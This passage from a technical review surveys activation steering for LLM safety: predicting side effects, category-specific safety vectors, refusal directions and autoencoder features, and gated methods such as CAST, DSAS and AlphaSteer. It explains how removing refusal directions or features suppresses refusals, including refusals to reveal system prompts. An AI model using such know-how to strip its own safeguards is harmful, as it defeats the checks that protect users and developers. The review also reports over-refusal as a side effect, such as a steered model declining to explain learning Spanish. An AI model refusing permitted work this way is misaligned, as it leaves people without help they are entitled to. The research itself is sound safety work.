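An invented example shows how this can reproduce the asymmetry between thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty in Gemma-3-4B. Suppose the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the disclosure vector is (0.6, 0.8). These unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which suggests that steering with either one should increase both behaviours. The map W turns them into (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 1.1). The probe for thoroughness is (2, −2), and the probe for disclosure is (0, 1).

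| Steering towards | After the map | Forecast for thoroughness | Forecast for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0.5) | 2 − 1 = +1 | +0.5 |
| Disclosure | (0.6, 1.1) | 1.2 − 2.2 = −1 | +1.1 |

Each vector increases its own behaviour, but the two side effects have opposite signs.

Ong and colleagues tested the method by forecasting effects for behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. They limited the main test to the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the most common sign.

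The new method is not clearly better than cosine similarity at predicting the sign of an effect. Cosine similarity was right for 66 to 75% of the effects it flagged, and when the researchers compared the two methods on the same set of cells, they could not distinguish the difference from zero. However, the new method also works for behaviours that have no effective steering vector, and it was better at ranking side effects. Its rankings had correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

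Those correlations are still low, given that measurement noise alone would have limited them to about 0.8 to 0.9. The tenth that the method flagged also contained only 18 to 23% of the largest effects, although the method gave the right sign for at least 90% of those.

A simpler approach was better than the new method at finding large effects. It averages the effects of all the other tested vectors on each behaviour, then ranks behaviours by the size of that average. Of the top five behaviours, 42 to 54% had effects in the largest tenth, compared with 25 to 34% for the new method. A studio that has already tested vectors for fraud and weapons should therefore start its hate speech test with the categories that changed most in those tests. The new method is more useful for a first vector, when there are no earlier results.

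The forecast may also help compare vectors. The length of Wv, which measures how strongly a vector's effect reaches the later layer, had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.79 with the vector's total side effects. Some of this correlation reflects differences in steering strength. After adjusting for strength, it remained clear in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, but not in Gemma-3-4B.

None of these forecasts gives effect sizes in points, so they can't show that a category will stay within its margin. But they can help a developer decide which categories to test with the most prompts.

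### Superposition as a possible explanation

Siu and colleagues suggest that side effects may arise from superposition, which Shi and colleagues define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French.

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. To store three features, a network could place their directions 120 degrees apart, giving each pair a cosine similarity of −0.5. Moving the activation by 1 along the first direction would then change the reading along each of the others by −0.5, even though those features had not changed. Shi and colleagues call this interference.

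In small artificial networks, interference does little harm if each feature is rarely present, because the network can learn to filter out small, occasional errors. Steering may be harder to filter out because it usually moves the activation at every token, perhaps by more than occurred in training.

Siu and colleagues present superposition only as a "candidate hypothesis". To confirm it, researchers would have to isolate the overlapping features behind a particular side effect and show that the steering vector acts on them, which current measurements of activations don't allow. The supporting theory comes from toy models, and nobody has confirmed it in full-sized language models.

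Simple overlap can't explain all of Ong and colleagues' results either. In the example with three directions, each direction affects the others equally, so side effects with opposite signs would require something more, such as later layers that transform the two vectors differently. The broad shift between elaborate and terse answers also suggests that many side effects share a cause, rather than each coming from a separate accidental overlap. Superposition could still play a part, but Siu and colleagues expect that a rigorous explanation will need to be specific to each model.

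## Whether one harm category can be steered on its own

The two large studies of side effects covered few pairs of harms such as hate speech and fraud. Two smaller groups of experiments come closer to testing whether one harm category can be steered on its own. In one, researchers built a steering vector for a single category and checked whether harmful answers in that category fell, but they didn't test any vector on a second category. In the other, they compared the directions behind different types of refusal, and the results suggest that steering towards one type increases refusals in general. All of this work used open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

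### Building a vector for one category

Bhattacharjee and colleagues introduced category vectors in 2024, and Ghosh and colleagues, an overlapping team, developed them into SafeSteer in 2025. Each vector is the average activation on a set of safe texts minus the average on unsafe texts from one category, so adding it moves the model from unsafe towards safe. The researchers took the activations from the attention step, where harmful and harmless texts were easiest to tell apart, and added the vector at every token, at the layer it came from. Their models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The 2024 study tested layers 14, 20, 25 and 31, and SafeSteer also tested layer 16. Layer 14 worked best in most cases.

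The safe texts can match the harm category or be generic. To make matched texts, GPT-4 rewrote each harmful CatQA question into a safe one with as few changes as possible. For example, a question about using a Trojan for identity theft became one about protecting yourself from a Trojan. The generic texts were the same for every category, and were either ordinary instructions from Alpaca or examples that BeaverTails labels "safe".

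For some of the vectors, the researchers also prune the text pairs. They measure the length of the difference between the model's activations for each unsafe text and its safe partner, then average only the differences longer than the median. If four pairs differ by 2, 3, 5 and 8, the median is 4 and only the last two pairs count. They reason that a small difference means the model barely distinguishes the harmful question from the harmless one. Pruning reduced unsafe answers in all three CatQA categories tested, in both models. However, a difference can also be large because GPT-4 changed the topic. One rewrite turned a question about drugging someone into one about laboratory safety, and pruning would tend to keep such pairs.

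In a "guided" version, GPT-4 labels the model's answer to each prompt, and the activations go into the safe or unsafe average according to that label. A harmful question that the model refuses therefore counts as safe, which may build refusal into the vector. SafeSteer has a similar feature, which is surprising because the method is meant to avoid refusals. To improve its vectors, Ghosh and colleagues kept only the generic safe examples whose answers contained some form of refusal.

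### Results by category

These are the CatQA results for Llama-3-8B before and after steering with the unguided vectors. GPT-4 judged safety, and a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) scored quality on scales that usually run from 0 to 4.

| Category | Safe texts | Unsafe answers (%) | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Matched | 87.5 → 0 | 0.54 → 0.65 | 2.45 → 1.44 |
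| Adult content | Generic | 87.5 → 0 | 0.87 → 1.00 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | Matched | 92.5 → 0 | 0.96 → 0.52 | 2.97 → 1.87 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | Generic | 92.5 → 0 | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Physical harm | Matched | 80 → 0 | 1.07 → 0.50 | 2.93 → 1.95 |
| Physical harm | Generic | 80 → 0 | 1.25 → 0.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

With matched texts, removing the unsafe answers lowered coherence by about one point in every category. Coherence fell less with generic texts, and it rose on adult content.

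The best balance came from guided vectors on BeaverTails. In Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers on terrorism and organised crime fell from 85.3% to 7.3%, while helpfulness rose from 0.48 to 1.79 and coherence from 2.49 to 2.66. The results for child abuse and hate speech were similar, but helpfulness rose less.

The CatQA figures are less certain than they look. They are the best results among the layers tried, which favours the method. A rate of 92.5% in a category with 50 questions suggests that the test used 40 of them, which would leave only ten for building the vector unless the two sets overlapped. Zero unsafe answers out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Before any steering, the model's coherence on adult content was 2.45 in one comparison and 2.72 in the other, so a difference of 0.3 may mean little.

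Llama-2-7B raises a more serious problem, which is that steering may lower the rate of unsafe answers by making the answers incoherent. Matched vectors reduced its unsafe answers from 80% to 65% for hate, harassment and violence and from 80% to 55% for physical harm, while generic vectors reduced both to zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues print four randomly chosen answers from this model under generic steering. The three from these two categories are strings of words such as "the" and "of". The fourth is readable and comes from adult content, where unsafe answers fell only from 70% to 60%. These four answers suggest that incoherence caused much of the apparent success, though they are too few to prove it.

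This would not have been apparent from the reward model's scores. Its helpfulness score for hate, harassment and violence rose slightly under generic steering, from 0.66 to 0.73, and coherence fell only from 2.29 to 1.97.

The answers under matched steering are readable, but one defines hate speech as speech that does not discriminate against anyone. SafeSteer can also fail to suppress the category it targets. When asked for jokes about Mexicans, a model steered against hate speech listed hostile stereotypes about immigrants and drug cartels.

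### What the category tests left out

The only harmful prompts used to test each vector came from its own category. The two papers therefore fill in only the diagonal cells of the cross-effect matrix, for three CatQA and three BeaverTails categories. Neither their main results nor their appendices show, for example, how the hate speech vector affects responses to fraud prompts, or how the physical harm vector affects responses to adult content prompts.

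The papers also report no results on benign prompts. The helpfulness and coherence scores come from answers to the harmful test prompts, so they don't show whether a steered model would still discuss locks with a player or give someone a bread recipe. The papers also don't count refusals separately from safe answers on the topic.

Ghosh and colleagues present category vectors as a way to restrict some harms and still allow others, as the crime game requires. They show that the vectors can suppress the targeted category, but they don't test whether the vectors still allow the others. They also suggest that vectors might transfer from one category to another, which they see as an advantage when new harms appear, but such transfer would be a failure of selectivity.

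### What the success of generic safe data suggests

If a vector for hate speech works as well with ordinary instructions as with matched questions, it may rely on something that separates harmful requests in general from ordinary ones. For example, suppose a model represents requests with three numbers: how much they concern ethnic or religious groups, how much they concern money, and how harmful they are.

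| Requests | Groups | Money | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Matched harmless questions about groups | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraud | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Matched harmless questions about money | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Generic instructions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With matched texts, the topic cancels out, so the hate speech and fraud vectors are both (0, 0, −5) and neither is specific to its category. With generic texts, the hate speech vector is (−5, 0, −5) and the fraud vector is (0, −5, −5). These look quite different, with a cosine similarity of 25/50 = 0.5, but adding the hate speech vector to a fraud request gives (0, 5, 6) + (−5, 0, −5) = (−5, 5, 1), so the fraud request no longer registers as harmful either.

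A model could instead represent the harmfulness of hate speech and of fraud separately. The matched vectors would then differ, and each might not affect the other category. Testing a vector only on its own category can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the vector would work on that category in either case.

The success of generic data could also have other explanations. In the example, the generic vectors have a length of about 7.1 and the matched ones a length of 5, so the generic vectors move the activation further at the same multiplier. Incoherence probably contributed in Llama-2-7B. The researchers could compare generic with matched texts only on CatQA, because they had no matched texts for BeaverTails. The results are therefore only tentative evidence of a shared component.

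### Different directions, similar refusals

The refusal studies give more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts. Some contain harmful requests, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others contain requests that a model might decline because they are incomplete, need an ability it lacks, or treat it as a person.

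The paper gives typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions in Gemma-2-9B, and some pairs are nearly perpendicular. However, most pairs in that range include at least one set that isn't about safety. The directions for the four groups of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench are much more alike, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.92, and hate speech and crime are the closest pair. Two directions built from different samples of hate speech prompts have a similarity of about 0.99, so the gap between hate speech and crime is probably real, though small.

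Two types of refusal can have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 without sharing a mechanism, so the effect of steering is better evidence of a shared one. Ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the mean activations for two refused sets and the harmless set are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless mean to the two refused means are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even if the refused sets have nothing special in common.

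The researchers measured that effect with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The table shows the results for five of the directions in Gemma-2-9B at three steering strengths. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of benign ones.

| Direction built from refusals of | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94 / 22 | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 |
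| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

The hate speech and crime directions have almost identical effects. At α = 60, both make the model refuse everything, so neither is selective at that strength. The last two directions need more strength and also make the model refuse benign prompts more often. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B showed the same general pattern.

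The results at weaker settings are less conclusive. The paper reports refusals only for all harmful prompts combined, so the hate speech direction might affect hate speech prompts before it affects fraud prompts. The test set would hardly reveal this, because the model already refused at least 94% of the harmful prompts at α = 10. The increases within the table are also easier to interpret than a comparison with the unsteered model. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model had refused half of each kind, yet the steered model refused far fewer than half of the benign prompts at the weakest setting.

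Two directions can differ and still have the same effect if the later layers respond mainly to what they have in common, as with harmfulness in the invented example. Several signals might also each trigger the same refusal, and experiments that removed directions support this second explanation. In Gemma-2-9B, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of refusals on a mixed test set. Removing directions built from mixtures of the 11 sets stopped 43 to 79% on average, depending on how the researchers chose the prompts. It seems that one signal is enough to cause a refusal, and removing one usually leaves others in place. The pattern was weaker in Qwen-7B, where some single directions had broad effects.

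The directions also produce different styles of refusal, but these styles hardly distinguish the harm categories. In all three models, most refusals produced by the hate speech, crime and advice directions described the request as unsafe or unethical.

### Shared and category-specific features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation in more detail, as a combination of a few features chosen from the thousands it has learned. The autoencoders used for Gemma-2-9B have 16,384 features per layer.

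For each set of prompts, *There Is More to Refusal* ranks the features by how much more often they are active on refused harmful prompts than on benign prompts the model answered. A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 20% of the answered ones would score 0.7. Steering with the top ten hate speech features had much the same effect as steering with the full direction. At the highest strength, Gemma-2-9B refused every harmful prompt and 93% of the benign ones. Steering with randomly picked features had much weaker effects.

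The feature lists also overlap heavily. At layer 20, hate speech and crime share 951 of their top 1,000 features. The paper interprets this as a core of features common to all types of refusal, plus a longer tail of specialised ones.

The size of that core is uncertain. The paper reports that 893 features appear in all 11 lists at layer 20, but two of the lists have only 767 features in common, so 893 can't be right. A list of 1,000 features may also be too long. According to Khindkar and Povarova, only about 91 features are active at once in the autoencoder they used for this layer. The lower part of each list could therefore contain many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, which could inflate the overlap.

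The specialised features look promising for selective steering. GPT-4 labelled some as threats or harassment and others as help with crimes, based on the prompts that activated them most. But the labels depend on the prompts. GPT-4 labelled the same feature as malware on crime prompts and as translating attached media on prompts that need abilities the model lacks. The researchers did not steer with only the specialised features, so these features might also trigger general refusal.

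### Evidence that refusals can be separated

Khindkar and Povarova found two types of refusal that respond to different interventions. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the two types are about 75 degrees apart. Switching off 250 autoencoder features for each type in turn changed the refusal rates as follows:

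| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | System-prompt questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Linked to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Linked to system-prompt questions | 95% | 35% |

This is a double dissociation. General disruption is unlikely to have caused it, because switching off random features left the refusal rates unchanged and the model refused no ordinary questions in any condition.

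Half of the result depends on how one measures refusal. The rates in the table count deflections as refusals if they use the usual phrases. When a judge model scored compliance instead, the second intervention raised the score for system-prompt questions by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% interval −0.15 to +0.55). Formal refusals of these questions fell from 65% to 40%, but deflections rose from 35% to 50%, replacing most of the lost refusals.

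The test had only 10 to 20 prompts per category, too few to show that behaviour in the off-target category stayed the same. Even if none of 20 refusals changes, the true rate of change could be as high as about 14%.

The separation also depends on the layer. At layer 31, the side effect on system-prompt questions (0.65) was almost as large as the effect on harmful requests (0.75). Many of the top features at that layer concern apologies and warnings, whereas at layer 9 they concern subjects such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the late layer deals with the wording of a refusal, which both types need. They tested only three of the model's 42 layers, so they can't say where the change happens.

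Adding these signals was less selective than removing them. When the researchers switched on the features for harmful requests while the model answered 50 ordinary questions, it refused eight of them. It declined to explain how to learn Spanish on the grounds that learning a language could be dangerous. Random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. In the injection test described earlier, the direction for harmful requests also changed the wording of answers about the system prompt, a side effect that refusal rates would not show because the model kept refusing.

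The main limitation for harm categories is that the "harmful" prompts mix weapons, drugs, hacking, stalking and counterfeiting. The result shows that refusing all of these together is partly separable from protecting the system prompt, but not that one harm category, such as hate speech, is separable from another, such as fraud.

Training may be able to create the separation between categories that ordinary models lack. A categorical refusal token is a special marker that a model learns to produce when it refuses for a particular type of reason. Khindkar and Povarova cite *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, in which Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with such tokens, obtained separable directions for different categories, and used those directions to control several types of refusal. This is encouraging for developers who can retrain a model, but it is weaker evidence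 about unmodified models because the fine-tuning may have produced the separation.

### Refusals and safe answers

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. The double dissociation came from removing signals for two very different types of refusal, while the shared effects came from adding signals, including several for closely related harms. A developer who wants to suppress hate speech by making the model refuse has to add a signal, so the shared effects are more relevant. An ungated refusal vector built from hate speech will probably also make the game character refuse to talk about robberies, at least at high strengths. Lower strengths might be more selective, but the pooled test can't show whether they are.

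The refusal experiments don't show whether steering toward safe answers can suppress hate speech without affecting other categories. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which Khindkar and Povarova cite, found that steering harmfulness and steering refusal have different effects. A vector might therefore make an answer less harmful without triggering the shared refusal signal. But SafeSteer's safe examples can include refusals, which may bring that signal back into the vector. The results with generic data suggest that the harmfulness signal may itself be shared between categories. In that case, the hate speech vector would also make the character's fraud answers safer, which is a side effect if the studio wants those answers unchanged.

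A fairly small experiment could narrow this down by testing each of the three CatQA vectors on the prompts for all three categories. The published results cover three of the nine combinations, and the other six need no new vectors. Adding harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and labelling refusals, safe answers and incoherent text separately, would show how each vector suppresses harm. The CatQA categories are too small to prove selectivity, as shown earlier, but the experiment would easily detect a hate speech vector that also cut unsafe answers about physical harm from 80% to zero.

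## Applying the intervention only where it is needed

If a hate speech vector also changes answers about fraud, a developer can look for a better vector or apply the same one to fewer prompts. A gate does the second by turning the intervention on only when it is needed. Other methods change the intervention itself so that it barely affects the prompts the developer wants to protect. Researchers have tested the methods below on open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and on one with 32 billion. In most of the tests, they checked for damage only on benign prompts, so the results provide little evidence about other harm categories.

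### A gate on the prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, a gate that reads the model's own activations. It works in four steps:

1. Collect prompts that should trigger the gate and prompts that should not, and average the model's activations over the tokens of each prompt.
2. Find the direction in which these averages vary most. This is the condition vector, c.
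3. When a new prompt arrives, measure how closely its activation h lines up with c.
4. If the result passes a threshold, add the steering vector at every token of the answer. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

As a formula,

h′ = h + f(s)αv

Here f(s) is 1 if the similarity s passes the threshold and 0 if it does not. To get s, CAST takes the part of h that lies along c and calculates its cosine similarity with h itself. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the part along c is (3, 0), and s = 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. (The actual code also compresses large values before comparing.)

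A search over the first half of the model's layers picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate fires above or below the threshold, keeping the combination that best separates the two sets of training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3 8B, the gate for harmful prompts uses layer 7 and fires when s is below 0.048.

Lee and colleagues combined this gate with a refusal vector and tested it on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives refusal rates (% of prompts) for three of the seven models.

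| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 |
| | Harmless | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | Harmful | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 |
| | Harmless | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | Harmful | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| | Harmless | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

Adding a gate cut the seven models' refusal rates on harmless prompts from 46–99% to 2–7%. The gate also missed some harmful prompts, so six of the seven models refused fewer harmful prompts with it than without it. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests and did not resemble harmful ones, so this test would not reveal much over-refusal.

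### Gates for single harm categories

Lee and colleagues also built gates for five narrower subjects: hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. GPT-4o rewrote 1,300 ordinary instructions to fit each subject. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist" for crime planning.

To build each condition vector, they contrasted prompts on one subject with prompts on the other four and the original instructions. The hate speech gate therefore had to distinguish hate speech from crime, not only harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then measured refusals on all six groups of prompts, which gives whole rows of a cross-effect matrix. They report that a gate could add refusals in a chosen category and that reversing the refusal vector could remove them. A developer can also join conditions ("refuse if the prompt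 is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion") or flip the threshold so that the model refuses everything except, for example, health questions.

This is the most relevant test of a gate for the game studio, but it was easier than real use. GPT-4o had instructions not to mix subjects, so no prompt was meant to be both hateful and criminal. The scoring may also have overcounted refusals. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained any term from a list that included "illegal", "violence" and "harmful", all of which could appear in a helpful answer about a heist.

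Gates seem to work less well for categories that resemble others. When Lee and colleagues restricted a model to one subject, it refused other subjects more reliably if the permitted subject was hate speech than if it was legal opinions. Across subjects, the restriction worked better when the permitted subject was less similar in meaning to the others. A hate speech gate is therefore more likely to fire by mistake on harassment than on fraud.

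### How a gate's errors become side effects

A gate is a classifier, so the selectivity of a gated intervention depends largely on how often that classifier fires on each off-target category. If the prompts that trigger it respond like the rest of their category, then

gated effect = share of prompts on which the gate fires × ungated effect

Suppose an ungated vector reduces the rate of harmful answers by 30 percentage points on both fraud and harassment prompts. The developer adds a hate speech gate that fires on 10% of fraud prompts and 60% of harassment prompts. The reduction is then about 3 points on fraud and about 18 on harassment. If the test contains 900 fraud prompts and 100 harassment prompts, the gate fires on 15% of them overall, which obscures the much higher rate on harassment.

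The vector may work better or worse on prompts that trigger the gate than on other prompts. If the ungated vector makes 30 of 100 fraud answers harmless and the gate fires on 10 of those 100 prompts, the gated vector could make anywhere from 0 to 10 answers harmless. Developers should therefore measure the gated effect directly when the gate fires often.

When an all-or-nothing gate rarely fires, its firing rate is enough to establish selectivity. The model is unchanged on prompts that don't trigger the gate, so the rate of harmful answers in a category can't change by more than the share of its prompts that do. If the gate fires on none of 100 fraud prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than 3% of them in general, and so that the rate of harmful answers about fraud changes by less than 3 percentage points. The paired test described earlier needed about 1,200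 prompts for that margin when 10% of labels changed. Measuring the firing rate also requires no judge or generated answers, although the test prompts still have to resemble the ones users will write.

The same formula gives rough error rates for Lee and colleagues' main test. In Hermes 2 Pro, the results fit a gate that fired on about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones. In Zephyr Beta, the figures are about 83% and 7%.

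Gates can also fail on plainly harmless prompts. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) reran CAST as a baseline for their own method. With the gate, Llama-3.1-8B still answered 90% of the harmless lookalikes in XSTest, compared with 92.4% unsteered. But its accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell from 45% and 81% to zero, because most of the problems were on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. The same collapse occurred in the other two models they tested. They may not have found the best settings for a rival method, but the result shows why a gate needs testing on ordinary requests as well as lookalikes.

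The gate that reduced side effects in Siu and colleagues' benchmark had a similar problem in the bias experiments, where it fired too often and steered prompts that did not need it.

### Gates for each token

CAST checks the prompt once, before the model starts writing. If a player asks a game character about a robbery and gets a racist rant, a hate speech check of this kind probably won't trigger the intervention, because the player's question contains no hate speech.

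Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a method called DSAS that decides at every token and layer how strongly to steer. Let T(h) be the activation after ordinary steering, and let g be a number between 0 and 1. Then

h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

If the ordinary method adds αv, this simplifies to h′ = h + gαv. A token with g = 0.9 gets 90% of the usual steering, and one with g = 0.05 gets 5%.

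The value of g comes from a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. In the main experiments, each layer's classifier learned to separate 32 toxic sentences from a control set of 32 neutral ones. A further 32 non-toxic sentences helped define the steering direction.

To compare methods, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the steering strength and looked for the lowest toxicity within two limits on damage to the model. Accuracy on MMLU could fall by at most 3%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, could rise by at most 5%. The table gives toxicity scores as percentages.

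| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, ungated | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Because the limits apply to every method, the benefit of DSAS appears as lower toxicity rather than less damage. The limits also explain why CAST left MMLU almost unchanged here but scored zero on maths in the other rerun. A setting that reduced general accuracy that much would have exceeded the limit here.

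Both off-target measures use benign text, so the results don't show whether DSAS separates one harm from another. The classifier learned to separate toxic sentences from neutral ones, and its training didn't teach it to distinguish hate speech from harassment. A developer could train it to make that kind of distinction by adding harassment, fraud and robbery prompts to the control set. In a small demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and used matching sentences about other subjects as controls. A story about an old man in a forest continued normally with DSAS, but the same kind of vector without DSAS turned the story into a discussion of programming.

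The shortcut based on firing rates doesn't work with a graded gate, because g never reaches exactly zero. At α = 10, a token with g = 0.05 moves as far as it would under ungated steering at α = 0.5. If the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, g stays near 0.5 and every token moves about half as far as it would without the gate.

### Gates for each neuron

Once DSAS or CAST decides to intervene, it applies the whole vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two gates that also choose which neurons to steer, where a neuron is one number in the activation. For neuron i,

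h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α g aᵢ bᵢ vᵢ

The value g comes from CAST or DSAS. aᵢ and bᵢ are each 0 or 1, so the neuron changes only if both are 1.

The first gate, aᵢ, is fixed in advance and selects neurons whose values reliably differ between unwanted and wanted text. With 700 examples of each, a neuron qualifies if its value is higher for a random unwanted example than for a random wanted one more than about 61% of the time, or less than 39%.

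The second gate, bᵢ, can change at every token. It models the neuron's values in unwanted and wanted text as two bell curves, and opens only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. Otherwise, the intervention leaves the neuron unchanged. For example, if the unwanted curve has a mean of 4, the wanted curve has a mean of 0, and both have the same spread, the gate opens when the value is above 2.

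Fereidouni and colleagues used the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, but measured MMLU by the probability given to the correct answer. In Gemma-3-4B, toxic continuations fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS and to 0.48% with GAPS added. In Qwen-3-1.7B, they fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS and to 2.32% with GAPS added. The best Gemma result came close to the MMLU limit, with a 2.9% fall in that measure. At matched toxicity, adding GAPS gave equal or lower perplexity.

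A second experiment tested the removal of seven everyday concepts, including football, babies and churches, one at a time. With DSAS in Gemma-3-4B, the target concept still appeared 68% as often as before steering, and adding GAPS reduced this to 53%. A judge model checked only for the target concept. Running each intervention on prompts about the other six concepts would have produced a full cross-effect matrix and shown whether choosing neurons makes the intervention more selective between concepts.

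### Removing a protected behaviour from the vector

A developer can also change the vector itself. Let k be a vector of length 1 that represents a behaviour the model should keep. The developer subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along k:

v′ = v − (v·k)k

This is the same calculation as directional ablation, but the developer applies it once to the steering vector instead of repeatedly to the activations.

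The earlier example with three numbers (groups, money and harmfulness) shows the difficulty. The hate speech vector built from generic texts was (−5, 0, −5). To keep it from changing how harmful the model represents a fraud request to be, the developer sets k = (0, 0, 1), which gives v′ = (−5, 0, 0). The fraud request (0, 5, 6) then keeps its harmfulness of 6, but so does the hate speech request (5, 0, 6), which becomes (0, 0, 6). The vector now only makes the model represent requests as less concerned with ethnic or religious groups. Projection would reduce the vector built from matched texts, (0, 0, −5), to zero.

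Projection can therefore protect a category only if the target has a direction of its own. Even then, v′ moves the activation on every prompt, which may change the protected behaviour through later layers.

Sheng and colleagues tested a method of this kind called Surgical, which separates mistaken refusals from genuine ones by removing the component they share. Surgical was designed to reduce mistaken refusals, but they used it for the harder task of defending against jailbreaks. Compliance with the harmless prompts in XSTest fell from 92.4% to 62% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97.2% to 72% in Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 82% to 87.6% in Gemma-2-9B. The off-target tests again contained only benign prompts.

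### A map that leaves chosen prompts alone

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation. The formula is

h′ = h + αMPh

P is a matrix that removes everything the activation has in common with benign prompts, and M is a matrix that turns the remainder into a refusal vector. Sheng and colleagues construct them as follows:

1. Record activations for about 14,000 benign prompts.
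2. Find the directions that these activations hardly use. Together they approximate what mathematicians call the null space, and P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in it.
3. Record activations for 2,000 harmful prompts, and fit M so that MPh is as close as possible to the refusal vector for each of them.

Suppose that benign requests vary in the groups and money numbers but always have a harmfulness of 0. P then keeps only the third number, harmfulness. A benign request such as (5, 2, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), so M produces no steering. The hate speech request (5, 0, 6) becomes (0, 0, 6), which M turns into the full refusal vector. A benign lookalike with a harmfulness of 1 receives a sixth of that vector.

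The table compares the method with others on Llama-3.1-8B. The XSTest column shows the percentage of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model answered. The other columns show accuracy on 100 competition problems (MATH) and 100 school problems (GSM8K).

| Method | XSTest | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 92.4 | 45 | 81 |
| Refusal vector, ungated | 4.0 | 37 | 65 |
| CAST | 90.0 | 0 | 0 |
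| Surgical | 62.0 | 48 | 80 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.2 | 46 | 84 |

AlphaSteer scored close to the unsteered model on all three tests while refusing over 90% of jailbreak prompts on average, up from about half. Its small gains on the maths tests are probably noise, because each test had only 100 problems.

The protection depends on how well the benign examples cover what users ask. With 3,000 examples instead of 14,000, compliance on XSTest fell from 91.2% to 58%. But the protection can extend to subjects missing from the examples. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the maths examples, Llama's maths scores did not fall, apparently because the activations for maths problems still lay mostly within the space covered by the other examples.

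Another weak point is the choice of which directions count as unused. Real benign prompts use nearly every direction a little, so the researchers treated the least-used 60% as unused. Raising that share to 99% cut XSTest compliance to 78% and GSM8K accuracy to 33%.

AlphaSteer protects benign prompts from steering, but it treats all harmful prompts as targets. In the example, the fraud request (0, 5, 6) also becomes (0, 0, 6) and gets the full refusal vector. The studio could add fraud and robbery prompts to the protected set, but the protected prompts would then use all three numbers, and P would remove everything, including the signal needed to steer hate speech. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so some that are specific to hate speech may remain. Sheng and colleagues did not test this, and the large overlap between the features for refusing hate speech and crime suggests there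 may not be many.

### Gated steering, system prompts and filters

Lee and colleagues compared CAST with a simple prompt for restricting models to one subject. The prompt instructed the model to answer requests on that subject and refuse others. In most cases, models refused more requests on other subjects with CAST than with the prompt. However, the comparison counted only those refusals, so a model that refused everything, including requests on the permitted subject, would have scored perfectly. The comparison also doesn't show which approach is better at suppressing one harm and leaving the rest unchanged.

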